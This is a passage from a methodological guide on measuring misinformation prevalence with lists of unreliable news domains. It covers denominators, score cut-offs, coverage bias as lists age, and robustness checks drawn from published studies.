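Posts with several links also need a rule. Li and Gao labeled a tweet low-credibility if its links matched only Iffy+, high-credibility if they matched only their list of mainstream outlets, and "mixed" if they matched both. Other rules, such as counting any tweet with at least one unreliable link, are reasonable but give higher figures. Researchers should record the date of the snapshot, since a different snapshot can change the result.

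### Choose the denominator

Li and Gao could label only about 2.2% of their 40,302,075 tweets. Two-thirds of the tweets were replies, and only 9.9% of all tweets contained a link. Of the tweets with a link, about 22% matched one of the two lists. Expressed per 10,000 tweets, 990 had a link, 82 linked to unreliable domains and 138 to mainstream outlets. The three usual denominators then give very different answers:

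| Denominator | Number of tweets | Share that link to unreliable domains |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Tweets with a link | 990 | 8.3% |
| Tweets with a rated link | 220 | 37% |

All three percentages are correct. The first describes the whole conversation, including replies and jokes, the second what people link to, and the third the mix of reliable and unreliable sources among rated sites.

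The third figure depends heavily on the list of reliable sites, which Li and Gao compiled by hand. If their list had matched only half as many tweets, 69 instead of 138, the share would have been 82/151, or 54%, with no change in how often people linked to unreliable domains. A longer list of mainstream outlets would have lowered the share.

Figures based on all posts have a different weakness, because they fall whenever people post less news of any kind. Angermaier and colleagues found that from 2015 to early 2025, 0.81% of their random users' tweets linked to a site with a NewsGuard score, but from June to October 2024 only 0.37% did. The average score of the linked sites was almost the same, 80.4 for the whole period and 80.8 for those months. As a share of all tweets, links to unreliable domains would appear to have become much rarer, although the quality of the news people shared had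 barely changed.

Mixing denominators also distorts comparisons between studies. Reddy and Ciampaglia found that about 2% of rated links on Bluesky went to unreliable domains. The 1.5% in the vaccine study is a share of all tweets. Among tweets that linked to either unreliable or mainstream sites, the vaccine figure is 1.5/(1.5 + 7.8), or 16%. Even that isn't quite comparable to the Bluesky figure, because Pierri and colleagues counted a site as mainstream only if it scored above 80, and left out most sites with scores between the unreliable and mainstream ranges.

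Some papers instead report the ratio of unreliable to reliable links, which would be 82/138, or 59%, in Li and Gao's data. The ratio rises if people share more unreliable links or fewer reliable ones, so readers need both counts to interpret it. In the vaccine study, both happened in 2021.

### Decide where unreliable begins

Many researchers use NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. With that cut-off, the second most common unreliable domain in Reddy and Ciampaglia's data was msnbc.com, the site of a US cable news channel, and the top ten also included ohiocapitaljournal.com, a local news site. Someone who reads that 2% of news links on Bluesky go to unreliable sources probably doesn't expect that figure to include links to these sites.

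A cut-off of 30 is stricter and more likely to select sites that publish falsehoods. Nogara and colleagues chose it after plotting the scores of the sites linked in the tweets they studied. Most scores fell into two groups, one at 30 or below and one at 60 or above. The researchers labeled the lower group low-credibility and the upper group high-credibility, and left out the sites in between.

How a study treats the middle group also affects the result. Suppose that of every 100 rated links, 10 go to sites scoring 30 or less, 15 to sites between 30 and 60, and 75 to sites at 60 or above. A cut-off of 60 gives a prevalence of 25%. A cut-off of 30 gives 10% if the middle group counts as reliable and 10/85, or about 12%, if it is excluded.

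In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2023) selected the sites that fail NewsGuard's 22-point criterion on false content instead of using a cut-off.

With any yes-or-no label, a small change in the score of a site near the cutoff can cause a large change in measured prevalence. Suppose a site with a score of 62.5 stops naming its authors and loses 5 points. Its new score of 57.5 is below the cutoff, so it is labeled unreliable. If it receives 5% of all rated links, measured prevalence rises by 5 percentage points, although its articles are no less accurate than before. The average score of all rated links falls by only 0.25 points.

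*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) singles out binary labels as a threat to the validity of studies that use NewsGuard. In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, Jana Lasser, one of the team, recommends using the continuous score wherever possible, because the binary measure can vary widely as the database changes.

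Averages have a drawback too, because they can hide how many links went to unreliable sites. Nogara and colleagues found an average daily score of 61.0 for French-language tweets, 67.2 for Italian and 70.5 for German. An average of 61 could mean that every link went to a mediocre site. It could also mean that 61 of every 100 links went to sites scoring 100 and 39 to sites scoring zero, which would be a much bigger problem. Reporting the average along with the shares below 30 and below 60 lets readers tell these cases apart.

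### Count by post, by user or by day

The simplest way to compute the share is to pool all the posts, which gives the most weight to whoever posts the most. Nikolov and colleagues instead scored each user by the fraction of their shared links that went to unreliable domains. Suppose one person shares 100 links, half of them to unreliable domains, and nine others share 10 links each, all to reliable ones. The pooled share is 50/190, or 26%, while the average of the ten users' scores is 5%.

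Pooled figures can depend on very few people. In the vaccine study, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. received 13.4% of all retweets of tweets linking to unreliable domains. About 18% of all tweets linking to such domains linked to the website of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group he led. Pierri and colleagues repeated their analyses without his account and got consistent results. This test takes little time and belongs in any study of this kind.

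User averages are noisy for people who rarely share news, because someone with a single rated link scores either 0% or 100%. Requiring a minimum number of rated links reduces the noise but shrinks the sample. Angermaier and colleagues required at least five to estimate users' political leanings from the news sites they shared. Only 272 of their 9,741 random users (2.8%) qualified, and those people are unlikely to be typical.

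Showing a trend requires daily or weekly shares, which also become unstable when counts are low. The random sample in the same study had a median of 26 tweets linking to rated right-leaning outlets in each three-day interval. With 26 tweets, a single tweet changes the share by almost 4 percentage points, so each point on the graph should have its total next to it.

Weighting posts by views can mislead if the researcher adds up the weighted scores without dividing by total views. Angermaier and colleagues multiplied each tweet's inverted NewsGuard score by its number of views. Well-connected users then looked much worse than random users, which they call largely tautological because it only reflects audience size.

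### Check a sample by hand

Pierri and colleagues tested their labels on 50 random links to unreliable domains. Two of them independently read each page and looked up its claims, then settled disagreements by discussion. Four pages were no longer available, and they excluded one that appeared to be a personal blog post. They judged 38 of the other 45 articles to be misinformation and 7 to be factual. Six of the seven factual articles came from state propaganda outlets, such as Sputnik and RT, which often mislead by choosing which true stories to run.

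The study reports that 38 of 50 sampled articles from unreliable sites (76%) contained false or misleading content, or 84% of the 45 articles that the two coders could judge. The sample is small, so the margin of error around 76% runs from roughly 63% to 86%. The coding rule also tends to push the figure up, because an article counted as factual only if other sources backed up every claim in it, and any other article the coders could open counted as misinformation. The coders could also see which site each article came from, which may have influenced them.

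A check like this allows a rough correction. If 1.5% of tweets link to unreliable domains and 76% of the articles are misleading, about 1.1% of tweets link to a misleading article on a listed site. To measure a trend, a researcher would need samples from both the beginning and end of the period, because the sites may have become more or less truthful in between.

The sample contained only links that the list labeled unreliable, so it can't show what the list missed. Finding that out requires a second sample, drawn from the links labeled reliable and the links with no label, and ratings for the unlisted domains in that sample.

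Another check is to repeat the analysis with an independently compiled list. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) does this for links that politicians posted, using a database that draws on nine academic and fact-checking sources. Fewer than half of its domains (1,677) were also in NewsGuard's database, so most of the second list was new information.

### What source labels get wrong

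*False memories to fake news* (2026), a study of how academics have used the word "misinformation", criticises papers that define it as a link to an unreliable site. These papers often justify the definition by noting that earlier papers used it, but the hand check found that some articles on such sites are true.

Reddy and Ciampaglia's 2% figure for Bluesky could be too high or too low. They note that unreliable sites often republish articles from reliable ones, which pushes the figure up, and conclude that 2% is probably an upper limit. But they also acknowledge that NewsGuard's raters can't find every small or new site, and missing sites push the figure down. Nobody can tell which error is larger without checking links to both listed and unlisted sites by hand.

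Reliable outlets can also supply material for misleading posts. The Washington Post once ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true because the great majority of Americans had been vaccinated by then, and a large group can have more deaths in total even if each member is at much lower risk. But people could use the headline to argue that vaccines don't work. A domain list counts every post of that article as reliable news.

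Goel and colleagues looked for this pattern in the tweets of over 1.6 million US users between May 2018 and November 2021. They identified mainstream articles that were shared unusually often, given their popularity, by people who also shared stories from unreliable sites. They then used a program to search these articles for simple statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccines harm people", that were common on unreliable sites or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false. The articles contained 0.94 such statements on average, compared with 0.58 in other articles from the same outlets. The difference remained after they adjusted for the political leanings of the articles' audiences.

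These results are suggestive, but a shared phrase does not prove that anyone used an article to mislead. Goel and colleagues read nine of the articles about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had headlines that were easy to misread, two were old reports that people had revived in a new context, and four had no obvious misleading use. The study shows that domain lists miss this kind of misinformation but does not measure how much of it there is.

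Source labels may also lead to wrong conclusions about false claims, because a pattern that holds for unreliable sources may not hold for false claims. In Li and Gao's data, tweets linking to unreliable domains drew relatively more likes and retweets. The researchers then had a language model rate the claims in 400 of their labeled tweets without telling it how credible the linked sites were. The tweets with misleading claims did not show the same pattern. A further test gave a similar result, using 851 tweets with Community Notes, nearly all of which rated the tweet misleading.

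The largest gap is posts with no link, which made up about 90% of the tweets in Li and Gao's data. Angermaier and colleagues included such posts by assuming that people's other tweets lean the same way as the news they share. If 80% of a user's rated links went to right-leaning outlets, each of that user's tweets without a rated link counted 0.8 towards the right-leaning total. This can work for political leaning, but estimating misinformation this way would require evidence that people who link to unreliable sites also make false claims in their own words.

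## Work out how missing sites distort a trend

Missing sites distort a trend when the share of links that a list covers changes over time. If a list always covers half of the links to unreliable domains, a researcher's figures will be half the true ones every year, and a doubling will still look like a doubling. But coverage rarely stays the same. It falls as new sites open and rises as raters find them, and either change can look like a change in misinformation.

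### The bias formula

Suppose a researcher collects N links. U of them go to unreliable domains, and L of those go to unreliable domains on her list. True prevalence is U/N and coverage is L/U. If no reliable site is on the list by mistake, her measured prevalence is L/N, which is the product of the other two:

L/N = U/N × L/U

measured prevalence = true prevalence × coverage

In the ten-link case, that gives 40% × 0.75 = 30%. Growth factors multiply in the same way, so a measured change mixes the true change with the change in coverage:

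| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 ÷ year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |
| Coverage | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Measured prevalence | 3.2% | 2.75% | 0.86 |

Misinformation has risen by a quarter, and the researcher reports that it has fallen by 14%.

The fall appears when 5% × coverage is below 3.2%, so when coverage is below 3.2/5 = 0.64. In general, a real rise looks like a fall if second-year coverage is less than first-year coverage times P₁/P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the true prevalences in the first and second years. A 10% rise disappears if coverage falls by about 9% from its starting value, while a doubling disappears only if coverage halves, so large changes are much safer to report than small ones.

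Reliable sites listed by mistake raise the measured level but don't remove the bias. If the list wrongly includes the sites behind 0.5% of reliable links, the two measured figures become 3.7% and 3.2%, still a fall of 12%.

Dropping unrated links doesn't help much either. Suppose the list rates half of all links to reliable sites in both years. Links to unreliable sites then fall from 6.3% of rated links (3.2/(3.2 + 48)) to 5.5% (2.75/(2.75 + 47.5)). The bias would cancel if the list's coverage of reliable sites fell as fast as its coverage of unreliable ones, but that is unlikely because large newspapers rarely change their addresses.

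A researcher can also use the formula to work out how far coverage would have to fall to explain away a published result. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) recorded the browsing of 1,151 American adults and compared it with an earlier study of the 2016 election. The share who visited at least one unreliable domain fell from 44.3% to 26.2%. The formula applies to the number of visits but not to this share, because someone who visits an unlisted site may visit a listed one too. Those who visited any such site averaged 32.1 visits in 2016 and 22.8 in 2020, or about 14.2 and 6.0 visits per adult when those who visited none are included.

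If the true number of visits had stayed the same, the measured fall would mean that the 2020 list had only 42% of the 2016 list's coverage, for example 0.34 instead of 0.80. Moore and colleagues used 1,796 sites for 2020, while the 2016 study used 490. A longer list doesn't guarantee better coverage, but coverage seems unlikely to have fallen that far with an updated list more than three times as long. Moore and colleagues also included browsing on phones, which probably raised the 2020 figure. Exposure therefore very likely fell, though perhaps by less than they measured.

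Smaller changes are harder to judge. Moore and colleagues cite two studies covering 2016 to 2018, one finding that exposure fell and the other that it was "generally stable". They suggest that the studies' different lists may be part of the reason. Over the same years, Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu found that engagement fell on Facebook and rose on Twitter.

### A simple ageing model

Suppose a researcher uses a fixed list, and each year 15% of the unreliable traffic that still goes to listed sites moves to sites launched after the list was made. After t years, coverage is its starting value times 0.85 to the power t. With a starting coverage of 0.80 and a true prevalence that never changes from 4%, she would measure:

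| Years since the list's date | Coverage left, as a share of its starting value | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 85% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 72% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 61% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 52% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 44% | 1.4% |

True prevalence would have to grow by about 18% a year for the measured figure to stay flat, so a flat line over three years would hide a rise of 63%. Coverage would fall below the 0.64 threshold after about sixteen months, and a 25% rise in true prevalence would then show up as a fall.

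The 15% is only an assumption. The real rate depends on how quickly unreliable sites come and go, and on where their readers move.

### How fast unreliable sites turn over

Reveal, a US investigative news organisation, merged the main lists of unreliable sites, most of them from 2016 and 2017, into one list of 1,115 domains. Only 629 of them (56%) were still publishing. Many guides to spotting fake news had warned readers about addresses that imitate broadcasters, such as abcnews.com.co, but Reveal found only three such sites still running, down from many a year earlier. It also found that owners often took one site down and opened another.

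*Unreliable News Sites*, a draft index from the International Fact-Checking Network, gives a similar count. It combined five lists with 1,043 domains, of which 528 (51%) were inactive in November 2018. If the lists were one to two years old by then, roughly 30% to 50% of sites closed or moved each year. The two counts probably share many domains, so they are not independent evidence.

Some of the "inactive" sites had only moved. The network's compilers counted an address as inactive if it redirected visitors elsewhere. Their example is YourNewsWire.com, a conspiracy site that had started redirecting to NewsPunch.com. Its readers could follow the move without noticing, but a list with only the old address would miss every link to the new one.

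Even when a site really closes, coverage may not fall. It depends on what the people who used to link to it do next. Suppose 100 of 1,000 links go to unreliable domains, 80 of them to listed ones, and a listed site with 20 links closes:

| What people link to instead | True prevalence | Coverage | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the site closes) | 10% | 0.80 | 8% |
| Another listed unreliable site | 10% | 0.80 | 8% |
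| A new, unlisted unreliable site | 10% | 0.60 | 6% |
| Reliable sites | 8% | 0.75 | 6% |

The last two rows look identical to the researcher, although misinformation fell in only one of them.

Something like this may have happened to The Real Strategy, a conspiracy site that helped spread the "Pizzagate" hoax. *Disinformation, 'Fake News' and Influence Campaigns on Twitter* (Hindman and Barash, 2018) found more than 700,000 tweets linking to the site in the month before the 2016 election and 1,534 in a 30-day period the following spring. Twitter and Reddit had banned the site in between.

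Over the same interval, tweets linking to any of the 600 or so sites they followed fell from 6.6 million to 4.0 million, so The Real Strategy accounts for more than a quarter of the fall. Hindman and Barash treat its collapse as evidence that firm action by platforms works. They also note that many of the links seem to have come from a network of automated accounts, perhaps a rented one. If whoever controlled those accounts switched them to a site that wasn't on the list, part of the measured fall was links moving to that site.

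Large sites probably turn over more slowly than small ones. Hindman and Barash found that nine of the ten most-linked sites before the election were still in or near the top ten some months later. A slightly better model would therefore use two rates. Suppose ten big sites have 65% of the listed traffic, as they did in the 2016 data, and lose 5% of it to new sites each year, while the smaller ones lose 30% a year, the low end of the closure rate above. The 5% is a guess. Coverage falls by 14% in the first year, close to the simple model, but after five years 56% is left instead of 44%. The decline slows because the traffic the list still covers increasingly goes to stable, well-known sites.

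### Three ways to date a list

Whether missing sites create a false fall or a false rise depends on the study's design. The table below assumes that true prevalence stays at 4% throughout a three-year study, that a list has coverage of 0.80 when it is current, and that traffic moves between sites at the 15% rate. For dynamic matching, it also assumes that raters start with coverage of 0.50 and reach 0.80 by the end.

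| Design | Measured prevalence | Bias | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list from the start of the period | 3.2% → 2.0% | Later years are too low | Fewer and fewer listed sites appear in the data, and unlisted domains become common among the most-linked sites |
| Recent fixed list without closed sites | 2.0% → 3.2% | Earlier years are too low | Many of the most-linked unlisted domains in the early data no longer load |
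| Dynamic matching | 2.0% → 3.2% | Earlier years are too low, until raters catch up | Prevalence jumps when raters add sites, and those sites already had plenty of links beforehand |

A fixed early list is the design most likely to show a favorable trend. A team compiles or downloads a list for its first study, then uses it again a few years later to make the results comparable. The figures are comparable only in that both come from the same list.

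A recent list can miss older sites because compilers often delete sites that have closed. The fact-checking network removed all 528 inactive domains from its index, which makes sense for advertisers, who can't buy space on closed sites. Someone who applied that index to tweets from 2016 would miss about half of the sites on the original lists. Nikolov and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their 2017 list, although its compilers no longer maintained it.

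Methods that search for new unreliable sites can have the same flaw. In a sample of candidate sites from *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, 8% of the addresses were dead, 4% redirected to newer domains and 2% had stopped being news sites. The annotators classed none of these as unreliable. Those labels are correct for today's links but may be wrong for links from a few years ago.

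Dynamic matching avoids both mistakes if raters always lag behind new sites by about the same amount. Coverage then stays roughly constant, so the trend is right even though the level is too low. The method goes wrong if raters are still building their database. According to Lühring and colleagues, NewsGuard's coverage became relatively stable only in 2022, so a dynamically matched series that starts in 2019 may show a rise partly because raters were catching up. If new sites start opening faster than raters can review them, as may be happening with AI content sites, coverage falls and the series can understate growth, even though the researcher always uses the latest snapshot.

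Combining every snapshot into one list without deleting any sites restores the closed ones. It doesn't add the newest sites, so the last year or two of the series will still be too low.

A fixed list from the middle of a period can create a false peak. In *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites*, Chalkiadakis, Kornilakis and colleagues (2021) used more than 20 years of archived front pages to record, month by month, whether each site on the OpenSources list was offering news, showing something else or dead. The number offering news rose during 2016 and 2017, then fell suddenly. The paper suggests that the sites had served their purpose, or that lists and blocking tools had driven them out.

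The list's date is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern. OpenSources dates from 2016 and 2017, so it can't include a site that opened in 2019, and its compilers had little reason to add one that closed in 2012. After 2017, listed sites could close but no new ones could be added, so the number still offering news was almost bound to fall. The closures are real, but the graph can't show whether other sites replaced them.

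The share of links with any rating is a weak test of whether a list has gone out of date. *Matching rate of URLs of Decahose and Twitter panel* (2025) found that the share of links with a NewsGuard rating was stable over time in two sets of tweets, one of them a 10% sample of all tweets, and offered this as a sign of reliability. But most rated links go to reliable outlets, so the share can barely change even when the list misses many more unreliable links. Suppose 360 of every 1,000 links go to rated reliable sites in both years, and listed unreliable links fall from 32 to 27.5 per 1,000, as in the first worked case. The share with a rating falls only from 39.2% to 38.8%, although coverage of unreliable links drops from 0.80 to 0.55.

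### Old sites or old lists?

If most unreliable sites are long-established, lists should go out of date slowly. CRED-1 provides some evidence for this, as its 2,325 domains with a known registration date have a median age of 14 years. Loth and colleagues conclude that many misinformation sites are long-established and that a domain's age is not a strong signal of misinformation.

Their result may instead show that lists collect old sites. CRED-1 merges 825 sites from OpenSources with 2,040 from Iffy's index, and 193 are on both. The 632 sites that come only from OpenSources, which its compilers stopped updating in 2017, make up 24% of CRED-1. By February 2026 all of these were at least eight years old, unless an address had lapsed and someone had registered it again.

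OpenSources can't explain the whole result, though. About 1,160 of the dated domains are 14 years old or more. Even if all 825 OpenSources sites were among them, more than 330 would have come only from Iffy's index.

Lists that are still growing also get older. Suppose raters add the same number of sites every year, always find them when they are three years old, and never delete any. After ten years the sites on the list are between 3 and 13 years old, and their median age has risen from 3 to 8, even though the raters find new sites as quickly as before.

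A registration date also doesn't show when a site started publishing. Its owner may have bought a domain that someone else had held for a decade, and a closed site's domain keeps aging as long as someone renews it. Chalkiadakis and colleagues, whose sites came from one of the two lists behind CRED-1, measured publishing directly. The median site offered news for only two of the roughly four years between its first and last month as a news site. The 347 domains without a registration date may also include short-lived sites whose registrations have lapsed, and their absence would push the median domain age up further. Loth and colleagues attribute the gaps to server errors and missing records.

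More basically, the ages of listed sites can't show whether new sites are more likely to be unreliable, because that also depends on the sites nobody has listed. Suppose 1,000 sites that look like news outlets opened last year, half of them are unreliable, and raters have found five of the unreliable ones. The median age on the list would barely change, yet a new site would have a 50% chance of being unreliable. Whether a domain's age is a useful signal also depends on how old reliable news sites are, and CRED-1 contains almost no reliable sites.

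The ages of the domains in CRED-1 could reflect lists that mostly collect old sites, or a web where few new unreliable sites attract readers. Comparing the ages of listed and unlisted unreliable domains in a sample of current links would help distinguish these explanations.

### Count traffic, not sites

A list can miss hundreds of sites and still cover nearly all the traffic, because a few unreliable sites get most of the links. In the month before the 2016 election, the ten biggest sites in Hindman and Barash's data received 65% of the links and the top 50 received 89%. Both shares were the same the following spring.

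The other 550 or so sites accounted for the remaining 11%, an average of about 0.02% each. A list missing 100 of these sites would lose only about 2% of the links. For the same reason, adding NewsGuard's sites to Iffy+ changed little in the vaccine study.

Lists with different contents can also match similar shares of links. The independent list in *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* shares fewer than half of its domains with NewsGuard's database, but the two matched a very similar share of the links that US politicians posted. Both included mainstream outlets, however, so the similarity may come mostly from links to reliable sites.

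This argument from concentration probably holds for partisan sites with loyal readers over a year or two, but it relies on figures that come from the lists. Hindman and Barash used OpenSources for both of their periods, so a site missing from it could not have appeared in their top ten, however popular it was. Five months is also too short to show much about how fast the biggest sites change.

Concentration also makes a missing site very costly if it happens to be a big one. Grinberg and colleagues show how far a count of sites can differ from a count of traffic. Sites in all three of their tiers made up 5.0% of the political links that people in their panel could have seen, but the black tier, which came from earlier lists, contributed only 0.7 points of that:

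| | All three tiers | Black tier | Share in the black tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 300 | 171 | 57% |
| Share of potential exposures to political links | 5.0% | 0.7% | 14% |

The seven biggest sources, which produced more than half of the exposures, were all in the red and orange tiers. A researcher who used only the black tier would have had 57% of the sites but 14% of the traffic. Part of the gap comes from the black tier's stricter definition, which excludes sites like Infowars that mix invented stories with other material. But a researcher measuring all unreliable domains would still miss the other 86% of the traffic.

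The number of sites on a list can therefore be misleading in both directions. Only 704 of the 2,672 domains in CRED-1 appear in Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular websites. Loth and colleagues think the rest probably get little traffic, so adding another thousand domains like them would not improve coverage much.

Even tiny sites can lower coverage a lot if the list misses enough of them. NewsGuard had counted about 3,000 AI content sites by March 2026. If each drew as many links as the average small site in the 2016 data, they would attract 60 links for every 100 to listed sites, and coverage would be 100/160, or 63%. If they drew a twentieth as many, coverage would be 97%. The number of AI content sites is therefore of very little use for estimating coverage without some measure of how many people link to them or read them.

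Researchers also have to measure coverage in the same unit as the study. In the ten-link case, the list covers 75% of the links to unreliable domains, but if the AI site's story goes viral, the list covers 300 of 1,400 views, or 21%. A researcher who checked her list against links and then used it to study views would think she had missed a quarter of the views, when she had missed nearly four-fifths.

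## Test whether a trend depends on the list

A researcher rarely knows her list's coverage, so she can't correct a trend by dividing by it. But she can repeat the analysis with another list, or part of the same one, to see whether the trend holds. Two studies did this unusually thoroughly. One followed unreliable domains on Facebook and Twitter around the 2016 US election, and the other reran an analysis of politicians' tweets with several versions of NewsGuard's database.

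### Facebook and Twitter after the 2016 election

Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, merged five lists of sites and removed duplicates, leaving 672 sites. The lists came from Grinberg and colleagues (490 sites), PolitiFact (324), BuzzFeed News (223), FactCheck.org (61), and a study of the 2016 election by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (92). They took monthly figures for January 2015 to July 2018 from BuzzSumo, a company that tracks reactions to web pages on social media and had data for 569 of the sites. The Facebook figure counts shares, comments and reactions such as likes, while the Twitter figure counts only shares.

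Engagement with these sites rose on both platforms until the end of 2016. It then fell on Facebook from about 160 million a month to about 60 million, while shares on Twitter kept rising, within a range of 3 to 5 million a month. The ratio of Facebook engagements to Twitter shares fell from about 45 to 1 around the election to about 15 to 1 by mid-2018.

Almost all of the fall in this ratio came from Facebook. Twitter shares rose only slightly, from about 3.6 million a month (160 million divided by 45) to 4 million (60 million divided by 15). The ratio barely moved for three comparison groups: 38 major news sites, 78 small ones, and 54 sites about business and culture. A general decline in Facebook use therefore can't explain the fall.

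### Why the ratio is better evidence than the raw fall

Allcott and colleagues trust the raw Facebook decline less than the ratio. Their database may lack sites that launched or became popular late in the period. Site operators may also have changed domain names to escape Facebook's detection, and some readers may have lost interest in partisan news after the election.

The ageing model from the previous section can roughly estimate how much the first two problems could matter. Suppose the merged list was current at the end of 2016 and lost 15% of its traffic to new sites each year. By July 2018 it would have kept about 77% of its starting coverage, so a constant 160 million engagements would have looked like 124 million. To produce the whole fall to 60 million, listed sites would have had to lose about 46% of their traffic to unlisted ones every year. That seems high, but listed sites were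 closing or moving at a rate of 30% to 50% a year at the time, so the raw decline alone can't rule it out.

The ratio removes this problem if coverage changes by the same proportion on both platforms. Measured engagement on each platform is true engagement times coverage, so:

measured ratio = true ratio × (coverage on Facebook ÷ coverage on Twitter)

If a site moves to a new address, the list misses its links on both platforms. When coverage drops from 0.80 to 0.40 on both, each measured total halves and the ratio of Facebook to Twitter stays the same. List ageing could fully explain the observed fall from 45:1 to 15:1 only if the ratio of Facebook coverage to Twitter coverage had fallen to a third of its starting value.

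This could happen, at least in part. An operator whom Facebook has penalised might post links to a new address there while people on Twitter go on sharing the old one. A change in the mix of listed sites could also lower the ratio. Suppose one group of sites gets 100 million Facebook engagements and 1 million Twitter shares a month, and another gets 60 million and 3 million. The combined ratio is 160:4, or 40:1. If the whole first group moves to unlisted addresses, the researcher measures 60:3, or 20:1, although nobody on either platform has changed what they share. Measured Twitter shares fall by a quarter in this example but rose in the real data, so a change of mix can't be the whole explanation unless the remaining sites grew on Twitter at the same time.

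The PolitiFact and FactCheck.org lists also consist largely of sites that Facebook probably knew about, because both organisations worked with Facebook to check stories that its users had flagged. Those are the sites Facebook was most likely to demote, so the ratio could have fallen for them and stayed flat for unreliable sites that Facebook had not noticed.

Allcott and colleagues say that even the comparison between platforms is only suggestive. Both companies changed their products during the period, and a story that spreads on one platform often spreads to the other.

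### Repeating the analysis on parts of the list

Most of their further checks repeat the analysis with fewer sites, which was important because the five source lists overlapped so little. Of the 569 sites in the merged list, 453 (80%) were on only one source list, including 189 that were only on PolitiFact's. The ratio still fell when they removed each list's exclusive sites in turn, and when they kept only the 116 sites on at least two lists or the 19 on at least three. It also fell when they removed the five largest sites, and when they analyzed the largest tenth of sites and the rest separately.

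To account for site turnover, Allcott and colleagues looked separately at sites that became active after November 2016, sites still active in July 2018, and sites active from August 2015 to July 2018. They counted a site as active when Alexa, a company that estimated the popularity of websites, ranked it among the top million by traffic. The ratio fell from the beginning of 2017 in all three groups.

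Each group tests a different explanation. If old sites fading away had caused the fall, it should not appear among the newer sites. If closures had caused it, it should not appear among the sites still active at the end. The sites active throughout are the most useful against the change-of-mix problem above, because they neither opened nor closed during the period.

The paper and its *Online Appendix* give different sizes for two of these groups. The larger totals apparently count every site on the merged list, while the smaller ones count only the sites with BuzzSumo data. Grinberg and colleagues' black tier fits this explanation, with 382 sites on the merged list and 337 in the graphs.

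| Sites | On the merged list | With BuzzSumo data | Without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 672 | 569 | 103 |
| Active only after November 2016 | 308 | 226 | 82 |
| Still active in July 2018 | 286 | 214 | 72 |
| Active from August 2015 to July 2018 | 81 | 81 | 0 |

If so, BuzzSumo had data for 94% of the older sites (343 of 364) but only 73% of the newer ones (226 of 308), so 82 of the 103 sites without data were new. The analysis therefore lost some new sites because list makers had not found them and others because BuzzSumo did not track them. Some of the lost sites were probably tiny, but 72 ranked among Alexa's top million in July 2018.

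All 226 newer sites are in the data because a fact-checker, journalist or academic found them. The PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and BuzzFeed lists date from 2016 and 2017, so a site that launched in the spring of 2018 had almost no chance of being on one. If Facebook demoted the 226 sites soon after fact-checkers noticed them, and 200 unlisted sites took over their audience, the study would still pass all three checks. A group of long-lived sites has the same weakness, because its readers may have left for sites outside the group.

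The way sites are chosen for a list may make a later decline more likely. BuzzFeed picked sites whose stories had done extremely well on Facebook, and a site chosen at its peak will usually do worse afterwards. This would reduce the ratio of Facebook engagement to Twitter shares. The ratio also fell without the sites that only BuzzFeed had listed, so this effect can't explain the whole decline.

Allcott and colleagues ran one check that doesn't start from a list of sites. They collected claims that Snopes had rated false or mostly false, took keywords from the titles of the articles making them, and searched BuzzSumo for other articles with the same keywords. An assistant then removed articles that weren't spreading the claims, which left 9,540. An article on an unlisted site could enter this sample if BuzzSumo tracked the site and Snopes had checked the claim. The sample starts almost empty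 in 2016 and grows each month, so its totals are a poor guide to the trend. However, the ratio of Facebook engagements to Twitter shares again fell by half or more.

### Where their result does depend on the list

The result for the ratio held in every check, but the fall in raw Facebook engagement did not. Engagement fell for sites in Grinberg and colleagues' black and red tiers, which hold the worst offenders, but not for the 44 orange-tier sites in the data. A researcher who used only the orange tier would therefore have found no decline.

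Allcott and colleagues note that one would expect this if Facebook was mainly targeting the black tier and, to a lesser extent, the red. The timing fits less well, because the ratio in the red and orange tiers fell mainly during 2016, before the first of the twelve Facebook measures they list, dated 15 December 2016. They say they have no direct evidence of the cause.

They also tested whether Facebook users had lost interest in politics after the election while Twitter users had not, by looking at ten political sites that nobody had accused of inventing news, including Politico and The Hill. The ratio fell for these sites too, but mainly in late 2015, about a year before the election.

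The study is good evidence that the listed sites lost ground on Facebook relative to Twitter. It is weaker evidence that misinformation on Facebook fell by more than half, because that figure depends on the raw totals.

### A database that grows during the study

NewsGuard's database raises a different problem because it keeps changing. Lühring and colleagues used monthly snapshots from March 2019 to September 2024 to examine how much it changed and whether the changes could alter a study's result. According to a summary of their paper on the website of media researcher Fabio Giglietto, the database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288 and its average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6.

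The average fell mainly because low-scoring sites were added, and much less because the scores of sites already there were lowered, so the decline doesn't by itself show that news sites were getting worse. If the original 2,375 sources had kept their scores, the 9,913 additions would have averaged about 62. Analysts reviewed a source every 249 days on average, but its score changed only about once in 570 days.

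Lühring and colleagues found stability from 2022 on, particularly for the US, France, Italy, Germany and Canada, but NewsGuard was still adding sites. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* counted 8,178 domains in November 2022, so the database grew by about half in the next 22 months, although some of that growth may come from countries that NewsGuard added late. That is just under 2% a month, which looks small on a monthly graph.

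### Politicians' links, with one snapshot and with several

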